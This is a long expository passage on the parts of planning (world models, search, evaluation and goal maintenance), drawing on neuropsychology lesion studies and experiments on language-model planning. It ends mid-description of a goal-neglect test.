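Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs a world model to be competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Other researchers have argued that intelligent behaviour needs no world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine can keep looking at its surroundings and reacting to them.

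The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities stay fixed, and the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. The agent is a *policy*, a rule that maps a goal and the history so far to an action.

A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less,

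P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

Here δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

The theorem states that anyone who knows such an agent's policy can recover the environment's transition probabilities to within

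|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When a transition has a probability of 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.37 at depth 5, 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. So an agent that can achieve longer sequences of sub-goals must contain a more accurate model.

The proof uses a series of bets. For example, a sticky door might open on 70 percent of pushes. The agent will push it ten times and can aim for the door to open either at most r times or more than r times. A good agent aims for "more than 2" when r is 2 and "at most 9" when r is 9. As r rises, the best agent switches to "at most r" at r = 7. Its actions reveal which outcome it is pursuing, so an observer who sees the switch can infer that the door opens on between 65 and 74 percent of pushes. More pushes give a narrower range, and repeating the procedure for every action and state recovers the whole model. An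 imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

The argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate results. To open a door with one action, an agent needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not whether pushing works 90 percent of the time or 30 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain a world model.

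The method also recovered the transition probabilities from agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the method's average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is not true in much of ordinary life. The woman cannot return to four o'clock if she misses the post office, and nobody can try again after a fatal mistake. The proof depends on this assumption because its bets involve repeating the same action in the same state many times.

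Real agents also rarely see the full state. Goyal and Yadav extend the result to agents with a partial view in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, but they assume that someone can reset the environment and test the agent again. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also addresses partial views.

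A different objection is that an agent could "contain" a model without using it. For example, an agent could look up its actions in a table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. It would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could extract the transition probabilities from its choices, but it would never predict anything. Such a table would be far too large for most real environments, which makes a compact internal model more plausible, but this argument about storage is not part of the proof. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

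The theorem also applies to the agent as a whole. If a language model uses a separate simulator through its scaffold, the world model could be entirely in the simulator. The theorem is therefore compatible with prediction being causally separable from the other parts of planning.

The theorem says that competence at many multi-step goals implies a world model, but a system can have a world model without being competent or even having a goal. Richens and colleagues describe planning as working out a policy from a model and a goal, so the model alone does not determine what to do. They also note that an agent could have a good model and still fail because it plans badly. A simulator can predict the result of any action without preferring one result to another, which is why some researchers propose building AI that predicts without acting.

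A system could predict well and plan badly, but under the theorem's assumptions, every general planner must contain a world model. Because of this one-way dependence, researchers should not expect to find a double dissociation between prediction and general planning, and its absence would not show that they are the same ability.

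## Generating options and searching ahead

Option generation supplies the actions whose results a world model predicts. A planner can generate options by thinking of a new action, such as asking the neighbour to fetch the coat, or by searching through combinations of actions. The number of steps ahead it looks is its *search depth*.

The rules of a puzzle determine every permitted move, so the difficulty lies in searching through the moves. Someone designing a building or planning a holiday has no full list of options and has to invent some.

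### The Tower of London

The Tower of London, which comes from *Specific impairments of planning* (Shallice, 1982), mostly tests searching ahead. The tallest of its three rods can hold three beads, the middle rod two, and the shortest rod only one. The participant moves one bead at a time and can't move a bead that has another on top of it.

Suppose a red bead sits on a green one on the tallest rod, and a blue bead is on the middle rod. The goal is to have red on the tallest rod, blue on the middle one and green on the shortest. The quickest solution is to put red on blue, move green to the shortest rod and return red to the tallest. The first move takes red off the rod where it has to finish and puts no bead in its final place. Someone who looks only one move ahead has no reason to choose it over putting red on the shortest rod, which blocks green and adds a move.

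The number of possible sequences grows quickly with search depth. If all three beads start on the tallest rod, the top bead can go to either of the other two rods. One choice leaves four possible next moves and the other leaves three, so there are seven possible two-move sequences.

| Moves ahead | Possible sequences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 70 |

Many of the 70 are pointless, such as moving a bead away and straight back. The beads have only 36 possible arrangements, so a person who recognises repeated positions has much less to search.

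Two problems with the same number of moves can still make different demands. McKinlay, Kaller and colleagues (2008), in *Planning in Parkinson's disease*, gave Tower problems to 30 people with Parkinson's disease and 30 healthy people of similar age and estimated earlier intelligence. They varied the problems' search depth, which is the number of preparatory moves, like the first one above, needed before any bead can go to its final place. They also varied whether the goal showed which bead to place first. If the goal is a stack of three, the bottom bead has to go first, but a goal with three beads on separate rods doesn't show the order.

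More preparatory moves made the problems harder for both groups, by about the same amount, but an unclear order made them harder only for the patients. When the order was clear, the patients solved 91 percent of five-move problems in the fewest possible moves, compared with 94 percent for the healthy group. So these patients could look several moves ahead but had trouble working out the order. The evidence that an unclear order affected the two groups differently is modest (p = 0.034), and the patients took the test on their usual medication, which may have hidden other problems.

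### After frontal lobe surgery

In *Planning and spatial working memory following frontal lobe lesions in man* (1990), Adrian Owen and colleagues gave a computerised Tower to 26 patients who had lost part of one or both frontal lobes to surgery. The patients needed more moves than healthy people of similar age and IQ. But on a separate test, they could reproduce a sequence of moves the computer had shown them, so difficulty carrying out a sequence probably doesn't explain their extra moves on the Tower.

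The researchers also wanted to know how long the patients spent thinking, but slow hand movements can look like slow thought. They therefore added a "yoked" control condition, in which the computer played back each participant's earlier moves one at a time and the participant copied them. Copying requires the same movements as solving the problem but no planning, so the researchers could estimate thinking time by subtracting the copying time from the solving time. The patients moved more slowly than healthy people, but even after subtracting the copying time, the researchers found that the patients thought for longer after their first move. Their thinking time before the first move was normal.

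The patients may have started with an incomplete plan and had to work out the rest along the way, or they may have made a complete plan and forgotten part of it. The second explanation is plausible because they also did badly on a test that required them to remember where they had already searched. The yoked condition does not show which explanation is right, because it removes the need both to make a plan and to remember one.

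### An architect who could not develop his ideas

Goel (2014), in *Creative brains*, retells a case that he and Jordan Grafman first reported in 2000. The patient, PF, was an accomplished architect with a tumour of the brain's lining beside his right frontal lobe. His IQ and memory scores were still excellent, but his career had collapsed and, in his mid-50s, he was living with his mother. Goel and Grafman asked him and another architect of similar age and education to redesign their laboratory.

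The second architect began with an abstract sketch of how people would move around the space. He adapted it to show how they would work together, and then which areas would be permanent. He drew walls, doors and workstations only after that. Goel calls a step from one idea to a slightly different one a *lateral transformation*, and a step to a more detailed version of the same idea a *vertical transformation*.

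PF drew the existing laboratory from memory as accurately as the other architect did. But he did not sketch his first idea until two-thirds of the way through the session, and he was arranging furniture from the start. His three early sketches had little to do with one another. He explained that as a student he would have built each sketch on the last, but now he had "three or four contradictory directions".

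The case suggests that a person can know the facts that bear on a problem and still be unable to turn them into good options. PF could start new ideas and produced three, but he could not develop any of them into a workable plan by varying it. Goel attributes this to PF thinking about concrete details too early. PF may instead have been unable to judge which of the three ideas was worth pursuing, which would be a problem of evaluation. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from one patient and one comparison architect.

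A later experiment by Goel and other colleagues did not require professional training. Italian participants planned a week in Italy for an American couple who had different interests and a budget of $3,500. The researchers first checked that participants understood the information and helped them find any answers they had missed, so poor plans were unlikely to result from not knowing the facts. Patients with damage to the right prefrontal cortex made worse plans than both healthy people and patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex or the back of the brain. They committed early to poor plans without exploring the alternatives.

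Goel explains this, too, by excessively concrete thinking. But the travel planners settled on a plan too soon, while PF took most of the session to sketch anything and never settled on one direction. To explain both, Goel would need to specify when concrete thinking leads to haste and when it leads to delay.

People can also struggle with open-ended planning while performing normally on a tower puzzle. *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning* (Goel, Gossai and colleagues, 2023) tested 56 Vietnam War veterans with penetrating brain injuries and 14 healthy people. The 18 veterans with damage near the front tip of the right prefrontal cortex were impaired at planning trips but not at a tower task. Unfamiliar material lowered everyone's scores without affecting any group more than the others, which counts against the theory that such patients simply struggle with novelty.

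This is a single dissociation, so the travel task may just have been harder. It also required the veterans to balance several aims, which a tower task does not. Still, the result means a normal score on a tower task is weak evidence that someone can plan a holiday.

### Language models that choose one step at a time

A language model can know a great deal and still choose badly if it does not compare where its options lead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning has this weakness. They describe it as a "greedy" policy, which picks the action with the best immediate score:

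choose the a that maximises r(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s. A planner that looks ahead adds up the scores along each possible path and takes the first step of the best one:

choose the a that begins the path with the highest r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … 

If the dry cleaner is next door, a greedy planner might collect the coat first because that is the quickest errand to start. It would then reach the post office too late.

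The main experiments used questions that a model answers by moving through a network of linked facts. For instance, to find where a film's director was born, it could follow one link from the film to the director and another to the birthplace. Wang and colleagues gave the model a section of the network guaranteed to contain a route to the answer, which removed most of the uncertainty about the environment. They then kept the model the same and changed only how it chose its path.

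The "single step" method chose whichever next step scored highest. "Beam search" kept several partial paths open but ranked them by the scores of the steps so far. "Lookahead" simulated a short way along each path before choosing. FLARE simulated paths three steps long by default and used their outcomes to revise its estimate of each first step, then took only one step before planning again.

The researchers also set traps, which were first steps with a high immediate score that led to a poor part of the network.

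| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into traps more often than the single-step method, so considering more options did not make up for failing to look further ahead. Even FLARE recovered from fewer than a third of its first errors. Most of its advantage therefore probably came from making better choices early.

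An intervention supports this. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced the model to take a correct first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced it into a trap.

Better search could also make up for a weaker model. Across three sets of questions and two agent designs, the small Llama 8B with FLARE scored higher than GPT-4o with the single-step method in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, Llama scored 58.1 percent and GPT-4o scored 58.2. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models fall into such traps.

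Wang and colleagues also prove that greedy choice can do arbitrarily badly. If a planner scores action a above action b, there is always a possible environment in which a leads to nothing and b leads to an enormous reward. Beam search fails in a similar way if enough wrong options score above the right one to push it off the list. Looking one step ahead solves some environments in which every greedy policy fails.

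These worst cases do not show that greedy choice usually fails. An experienced chess player's first impression of a move may reflect what tends to happen ten moves later, so choosing the best-looking move can work well. Limited lookahead can also fail, because the reward might lie one step beyond where the search stops.

The larger weakness is the assumption that step-by-step reasoning is greedy. A model that writes "if I go to the dry cleaner first, the post office will be closed" has looked ahead, even though it wrote one word at a time. The researchers' own results support this objection. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4 percent of the time. Adding FLARE to an agent without that training raised its success rate from 61.3 to 77.8 percent. Wang and colleagues credit the trained agent with partial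 lookahead. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that looking ahead helps than that step-by-step reasoning cannot do it.

### Planning ahead inside a model

A model could also look ahead without writing anything down. Lindsey and colleagues looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found that the model's internal activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", before it began the second line. The model then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit".

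The researchers changed this activity to test whether it affected the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the model had more than one option, and the one it chose shaped the words before the rhyme.

Not every model seems to work this way. Nainani and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that the much smaller Gemma-2-2B improvised the same kind of poem. On programming problems it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even when the problems were similar.

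Both findings concern a few words of text. Choosing a rhyme and writing towards it is a simple form of planning, but it does not require the model to predict how the outside world will respond to a series of actions. A model that can plan a line of verse may still fall into the traps that Wang and colleagues set.

### Lack of ability or failure to use it

A planner that searches badly may lack the ability to search better, or may have that ability and not use it. The distinction matters because a prompt or a reward could quickly fix the second problem.

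One way to test whether people are unable to search ahead or just don't do it is to prompt them to search and see whether they perform better. McKinlay and colleagues told participants the smallest number of moves for each problem, and the computer prompted them to plan before they started. The difficulty they still had when the order of moves was unclear is therefore more likely to reflect a lack of ability. Owen and colleagues' patients thought for no longer than usual before their first move but made more moves overall. If a compulsory pause had brought them down to the normal number, that would suggest they could search well enough but started too soon. People with ventromedial prefrontal damage also look fewer steps ahead, but this may be because of how they value outcomes rather than a problem with search itself.

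In FLARE, the software organised the search and followed the links, while the language model suggested actions and compared the resulting paths. FLARE's success therefore shows that the model could often recognise a good path when given one, but not that it could have conducted the search on its own.

A fairer test would leave the software unchanged and only ask the model to write out where each option leads before it chooses. If it then avoided the traps, it already had the ability. If it predicted the traps correctly but still chose options that led to them, the problem would be how it used its predictions. Researchers could also vary how many steps ahead the traps are. A model that, when prompted, avoids traps two steps ahead but never those six steps ahead has probably reached a limit of its ability.

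A model that fails the written test may still have the ability, because a different prompt or more training might bring it out. If researchers found that a model internally represented the dead end before it stepped into the trap, and that strengthening this representation changed its choice, they would know that it had predicted the dead end but failed to act on that prediction.

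## Judging which option is better

Someone who knows where each option would lead still has to judge which is best. If the woman with the four errands buys food second, her frozen peas will spend 40 minutes in a bag. She may predict this correctly and not mind, while a neighbour whose world model gives the same prediction would evaluate the outcome differently and leave the grocer until last.

Evaluating a plan also differs from checking that it is valid, meaning that each step is possible when its turn comes. An order of errands that leaves the pharmacy until last is invalid because the pharmacy will have closed. When a goal is all-or-nothing, the two are nearly the same, since any valid plan that reaches the goal will do. The difference matters when several plans would work but some are better than others. For example, investing one's savings with an untrustworthy partner is a bad plan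 even though each step is possible.

### A man who could list his options

At 35, a man whom researchers call EVR had surgery for a brain tumour, which left him with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. Until then he had been prudent and responsible at work and in his private life (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published the case in 1985, and EVR appears to be the patient Damasio calls Elliot in his book *Descartes' Error* (1994).

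After the operation, Elliot needed prompting to get ready for work. When he had to sort a client's documents, he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort by date or size. He lost his job and then several others. He ignored his friends' warnings, went into business with a disreputable partner and lost all his savings. He also divorced twice.

This did not show in his test results. His IQ was in the superior range and his memory was normal. He also passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. People with frontal lobe damage often fail this test.

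Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then tested Elliot on separate parts of making a decision. To test whether he could generate options, Elliot was told about four awkward situations, such as breaking a spouse's flowerpot, and asked what the person could do. He came up with as many relevant solutions as the comparison group. To test whether he could foresee consequences, he was told about four temptations, such as a bank teller handing over too much money, and asked how events might unfold. He was scored on how often he took consequences into account. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) cites Saver's work as evidence that patients like Elliot still have their social knowledge and can use it in the laboratory.

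EVR could apparently judge options well when they were hypothetical, even though he judged badly when the decision was his own. He gave sensible answers to financial and ethical questions, such as whether to sell a stock after seeing its performance over the past month. His case therefore doesn't show that he kept option generation and prediction but lost evaluation.

Damasio explains this with the *somatic marker hypothesis*. When a person considers an option, emotional signals learned from past experience normally mark its likely outcome as good or bad. Without these signals, the options seem about equal, and the person has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow. This fits the afternoon Elliot spent on a filing system, but not his rash investment. Damasio describes impulsive choice as a related pattern, but a theory that allows for both slow and impulsive choices is hard to test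 on one patient.

Some of Elliot's failures may have come from losing track of a goal rather than from poor evaluation. He would sometimes stop sorting documents and spend the day reading one. His brain damage also extended beyond the ventromedial region, deep into the right frontal lobe.

Other researchers doubt that such patients' social knowledge is intact. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage higher up on the side of the prefrontal cortex, and 23 healthy people. Only the ventromedial group was worse than the healthy group at reading emotions from nonverbal expressions. The problem may not be unique to ventromedial damage, because a real deficit could go undetected in a group of nine. But it may explain some of these patients' bad decisions. A man who cannot tell that his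 business partner is uneasy may wrongly predict what the partner will do, and so choose badly even if he can still judge which option is better.

### Failing the same task for different reasons

Many studies of evaluation use the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws cards from several decks without knowing how they differ. Cards from a risky deck might pay $100 each, but every ten cards bring $1,250 in losses, so the player ends up losing $250. Cards from a safe deck might pay only $50 each, but every ten bring $250 in losses, so the player gains $250. Healthy people gradually move to the safe decks. They also start to sweat slightly before they choose a card, which researchers measure as a change in the skin's electrical conductance.

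People with ventromedial damage and people with hippocampal damage both do badly on this task, so their winnings alone don't show whether they have the same problem. McCormick and colleagues argue that they do badly for different reasons. Ventromedial patients keep choosing the risky decks, apparently going by the latest results, and their skin barely responds. Hippocampal patients don't favour any deck, and their skin responds more than usual. They seem not to have learned which decks are good, even when they can draw the next card without a delay.

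The ventromedial patients might overvalue gains, undervalue losses or ignore later outcomes. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes a reversed version of the task that helps to distinguish these explanations. Losses come first and gains later, and the good decks have larger losses at the start. Someone who overvalued gains or undervalued losses should choose the good decks. The patients still preferred the bad ones, which suggests that they neglect the future. But they could neglect it because they fail to predict it or because they give it too little weight, and only the second is a failure of evaluation.

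*Lesion mapping of cognitive control and value-based decision making* (Gläscher, Adolphs and colleagues, 2012) looked for the brain areas that these abilities depend on. The study included 344 people with brain damage, 165 of whom had frontal lobe damage. The gambling task measured valuation, and four other tests measured cognitive control, which includes switching between rules and holding back a response. After adjusting the scores for verbal ability, spatial ability and memory, the researchers compared the scores of patients with and without damage at each point in the brain.

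Poor performance on the gambling test was associated with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and some neighbouring areas. Poor performance on the control tests was associated mainly with damage to the upper side of the prefrontal cortex and to the anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain. The areas linked to gambling had almost no overlap with those linked to any of the control tests.

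Such maps can exaggerate a difference, because they leave out any area that narrowly misses the statistical threshold. Gläscher and colleagues therefore compared gambling and control scores directly in the 62 patients who had taken all five tests, and found a similar division. This is good evidence that the tests depend on partly different tissue, though none of the five was a test of planning. The evidence about evaluation is weaker, because only one task measured it and because, as the researchers note, damage to areas used for working memory can also lower gambling scores.

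### Wanting it less but choosing it as often

To use an evaluation, a person has to connect the value of an outcome to the action that produces it. In the notation of the formal picture,

value of action a = V(γ(s, a))

Reber, Feinstein and colleagues (2017) tested this link in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*. They compared six patients who had ventromedial damage with healthy people and with patients who had temporal lobe damage.

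*Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) describes the procedure. Participants learned that one key produced a sweet food and another a savoury food, which they had found equally appealing. They then pressed the keys to collect food to eat later. The researchers gave them a bowl of one of the foods and told them to eat as much as they could. Finally, the participants could use the keys to collect food again.

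Everyone rated the food they had just filled up on as less desirable. Both comparison groups then pressed the key for that food less often, but the ventromedial patients chose it as often as before. They could judge the food's value but did not act on that judgment. EVR showed a similar gap between his sensible answers and his decisions in life.

Manohar and Akam point out a flaw in the test. The machines kept delivering food in the final session, so participants could learn from the unwanted capsules as they arrived, without having to predict them. The patients may simply have been slow to change a habit. Withholding the food until after the session would prevent this learning. A second experiment, in which one key stops working, would show whether the patients have trouble changing any habit.

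The problem could also be with prediction. The patients learned to press the keys normally, but someone can learn that a key is worth pressing without thinking about which food it brings. If the patients did not think of the particular food, V was intact but had nothing from γ to evaluate.

Ventromedial damage seems to make people's preferences less stable, but not incoherent. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, had patients choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The patients' choices varied more than other people's but were consistent with transitive preferences, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The review *Economic and social values in the brain* adds that when studies do find inconsistent choices after such damage, the effects are small.

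Some decisions may even improve after damage to the inner part of the prefrontal cortex. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, asked people to choose the option more likely to win and then bet on it. Healthy people let their previous bet and the option they had rejected influence them. Patients with this damage were less biased, which we would not expect if they had generally lost the ability to judge options.

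### Four in a row

*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, by Eleanor Holton and colleagues, used a board game to study evaluation and search in the same task. Two players take turns placing pieces on a grid of four by nine squares, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can consider them all.

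The players were ten patients with ventromedial damage, eight patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 30 healthy people of similar age. Each played 40 games against computer opponents, which became easier after a loss and harder after two wins. The two patient groups had similar scores on standard tests of memory, attention and reasoning.

The researchers measured playing strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The median was −66 for the ventromedial group, 33.5 for the other patients and 27.5 for the healthy people. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent in games between them. Patients with more ventromedial damage tended to play worse, but total damage was not associated with weaker play.

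To find out why the ventromedial patients played worse, Holton and colleagues fitted a computer model of planning to each person's moves. The model evaluates a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square empty. Leaving out a factor that favours the side about to move, its value function is

V(s) = centre score + Σ wᵢ fᵢ(s, own) − Σ wᵢ fᵢ(s, opponent) + noise

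Here fᵢ is the number of patterns of type i that a player has, and wᵢ is the value of each one. The centre score rewards pieces near the middle of the board. The model explores the most promising moves first, assuming each side will choose its best reply, and discards any move that looks much worse than the best one.

From the fitted model, the researchers calculated three measures for each person:

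- *Search depth* is the average number of moves in the line of play that the model considers best.
- *Heuristic quality* is how closely the values from the person's weights match the true values of the positions.
- *Feature drop rate* is the chance of overlooking a pattern that is on the board.

The table shows the p-values for the ventromedial group's results, meaning how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

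| Ventromedial group's result | Compared with other patients | Compared with healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker play | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| More overlooked patterns | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Shallower search | 0.013 | 0.073 |
| Poorer heuristic quality | 0.072 | 0.078 |

Holton and colleagues conclude that ventromedial damage leads people to overlook relevant patterns and to search less deeply. They found no significant loss of heuristic quality. Adjusting for age and education did not change these conclusions.

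The evidence for more overlooked patterns is by far the strongest. The last three rows contain six comparisons, so a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008. Only the two comparisons for overlooked patterns meet that threshold. When the patients are compared with healthy people, the evidence for shallower search (p = 0.073) is barely stronger than the evidence for poorer heuristic quality (p = 0.078). The study therefore doesn't show that these patients lost search but kept evaluation. With only ten patients, it could easily have missed a moderate loss of heuristic quality.

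The measures also overlap. A player who overlooks a pattern will misjudge the position, even if she knows what such a pattern is worth. Holton and colleagues suggest that the patients may not have looked at the pattern, or may have seen it but failed to combine it with everything else. They suggest that eye tracking could help distinguish these possibilities. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* supports a role for attention. In that study of 23 people with brain damage, those with ventromedial damage were less inclined to persist with a goal after switching became the better option. The researchers link this to weaker attention to the chosen goal.

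Poor evaluation can make search shallower too. Suppose a player values a move at 5 because it creates three in a row, and values her other moves at 3. If she discards any move more than 4 points below the best, she will normally explore this one. But if she overlooks the pattern and values the move at −2, it falls 5 points below the best, and she discards it without seeing where it leads. The researchers calculated search depth by running the whole model with each person's settings, including the weights and the feature drop rate, so a difference in depth may not come from the search process. Heuristic quality, however, does not depend on the search settings.

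Good evaluation can also make up for shallow search, and deep search can make up for poor evaluation. A player who knew the true value of every position would only have to look one move ahead, while one who could search to the end of every game would only have to recognise a win, a loss or a draw. This makes it hard to tell from someone's moves alone whether their search or their evaluation is weak. Clear evidence that the two are separate parts of planning would require some patients who search deeply with poor weights and others who search shallowly with good ones, and this study found neither group.

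The same researchers found no difference between their three groups on the two-step task, where none of the groups showed clear signs of planning. However, all three responded more slowly after an unlikely transition. They had apparently learned what usually followed each choice but did not use this knowledge when choosing.

### How accurate a judge has to be

In an AI system, researchers can change the component that judges solutions and leave everything else alone. Ziru Chen, Michael White and colleagues (2024) did this in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, using database queries and mathematics problems. They compared three ways of combining the judge with a component that proposed solutions. The simplest, re-ranking, generated complete solutions and picked the one with the highest score. Tree search used the judge to decide which partial solutions to extend. The third method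 repeatedly revised solutions. Tree search and repeated revision did significantly better than re-ranking only when the judge was at least 90 percent accurate, which the language models of the time were not.

A judge may need to be very accurate because bad plans can greatly outnumber good ones. Suppose a model writes 100 plans and ten of them are good. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time will approve nine of the good plans, but also nine of the 90 bad ones. A plan chosen at random from those it approves has only a 50 percent chance of being good, though that is five times the chance without a judge.

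A search that relies on the judge at every step is more fragile. If the search must choose correctly between two branches ten times in a row and cannot go back, a judge that is right 90 percent of the time will lead it to succeed on only about 35 percent of attempts.

| Judge's accuracy | Approved plan is good | Ten correct choices in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 11% |
| 90% | 50% | 35% |
| 99% | 92% | 90% |

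Real searches can return to an earlier branch, so errors do less damage than the last column implies. But the table also assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If a judge consistently overrates one kind of bad plan, generating more candidates makes it more likely to pick a plan of that kind. This may be why beam search fell into more traps than the single-step method in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

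Those experiments also suggest that how accurately a language model judges options depends on what it is judging. The model judged first steps poorly but was better at judging where they led, so some of what looked like bad evaluation came from not looking ahead.

In both sets of experiments, the model searched for a correct answer. Choosing between a cheap plan and a safe one when both would work requires judging whether cost or safety matters more. A judge that is 99 percent accurate at spotting correct answers would approve both plans and give no reason to prefer either.

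## Keeping a goal in force

Goal maintenance can fail in at least three ways. If the woman with the four errands meets a friend on her way to the post office, she could forget that she has a parcel to send. She could walk past the post office even though she would remember the parcel if asked. Or she could go for a quick coffee and never get back to her errands. But if the friend convinces her that the parcel can wait until Monday, she has changed her mind, and her goal maintenance has not failed.

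Psychologists use the term *prospective memory* for carrying out an intention later, at the right moment, and *retrospective memory* for recalling facts and past events. Healthy people have lapses of prospective memory too. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* gives the example of someone who turns on a computer to pay the bills, sees emails and starts answering them instead. This is a "capture error", in which a more noticeable or familiar action displaces the intended one.

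### Three patients who spent too long on each task

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Shallice and Burgess describe three people with head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two also did well on various other frontal lobe tests. But all three had severe difficulty with two tests that required them to divide their time between several simple tasks.

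One was the Six Elements test. *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes a version with three kinds of task (naming pictures, arithmetic and dictation), each in two parts. Participants have limited time and must follow a rule about switching between tasks. They are scored on how many parts they attempt without breaking the rules, so they do best by leaving each part unfinished and moving on, which they must do without any external cue.

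The other was the Multiple Errands test, which takes place in a real shopping street. Participants have to buy a few small items, find out some information and get to a certain place at a set time. They have to follow rules while doing so, such as entering a shop only to buy something.

The patients typically spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and low motivation as explanations. They argue that the patients had formed the right intentions but could not reactivate them after a delay without a prompt from their surroundings.

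However, a person who had divided up the time badly from the start would also spend too long on each task, and that would be a problem with the plan. The same ambiguity affects Penfield and Evans's patient, who was Penfield's sister. *Cooking breakfast after a brain injury* (Tanguay, Davidson and colleagues, 2014) quotes his account of a supper she tried to prepare. When supper was due, the food was all there, but the salad was not ready and she had not started the meat. She had remembered what she needed, but may never have worked out when to start each dish.

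### Separate scores for the plan and its pursuit

Burgess and colleagues (2000), in *The cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates of multitasking*, dealt with this problem by scoring the stages of a multitasking test separately. They tested 60 people with damage to limited areas of the brain and 60 healthy people of similar age and IQ. They scored each person on learning the task, remembering its rules after a delay, planning, following the plan and recalling what they had done.

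| Area of damage | What was impaired |
|---|---|
| Left posterior cingulate (inner surface, towards the back) and nearby nerve fibres | Everything except planning |
| Left anterior cingulate | Remembering the rules after a delay |
| Inner and front parts of the left frontal lobe, especially area 10 | Keeping to the rules and switching tasks |
| Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (upper, outer side) | Planning |

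People with damage in the first area could plan normally but had trouble following their plans, while planning problems were associated with damage elsewhere. This is the most direct human evidence that making a plan and pursuing it are causally separable.

Burgess and colleagues then used structural equation modelling, a method that tests whether a proposed set of underlying abilities can account for the correlations between scores. Their results suggested three abilities: retrospective memory, prospective memory and planning. Prospective memory and planning both draw on retrospective memory, because people must learn a rule before they can plan around it or follow it. A severe loss of retrospective memory should therefore impair the other two abilities.

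The study's sample of 120 people is small for this method, and different models can fit the same correlations. The results in the table are for groups, so they don't show that any individual patient planned badly and did everything else well. Damage to nerve fibres can also disconnect distant regions, which makes it hard to say where an ability is located, and Burgess and colleagues offer their map only tentatively.

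The scores for planning and following the plan also depend on each other. Someone with a vague plan has little to deviate from, so she might score badly on planning and well on following the plan even if both abilities were impaired. The study still supports separating goal maintenance from planning in the narrow sense. But it gave planning only one score, which combines predicting, generating options and evaluating them, so it cannot show whether planning itself consists of several abilities.

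The rule-breaking that Burgess and colleagues found after left frontal damage is also hard to interpret, because such patients may break rules even on much simpler tests. In *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex*, people had to say words beginning with a given letter. Patients with left frontal damage broke the rules more often than healthy people or patients with right frontal damage. This test has no side tasks to return from, so rule-breaking on a multitasking test may not be a failure to keep a goal in force.

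### Knowing a rule without following it

John Duncan and colleagues described *goal neglect*, in which a person can state a rule but makes no attempt to follow it. *Inattention and task switching performance* explains their test. Pairs of letters or digits flash on either side of a dot, and an instruction at the start tells the participant which side to watch. She reads aloud the letters on that side and ignores the digits. After ten pairs, a plus or minus sign appears for a fifth of a second, indicating which side to watch for the last three pairs.

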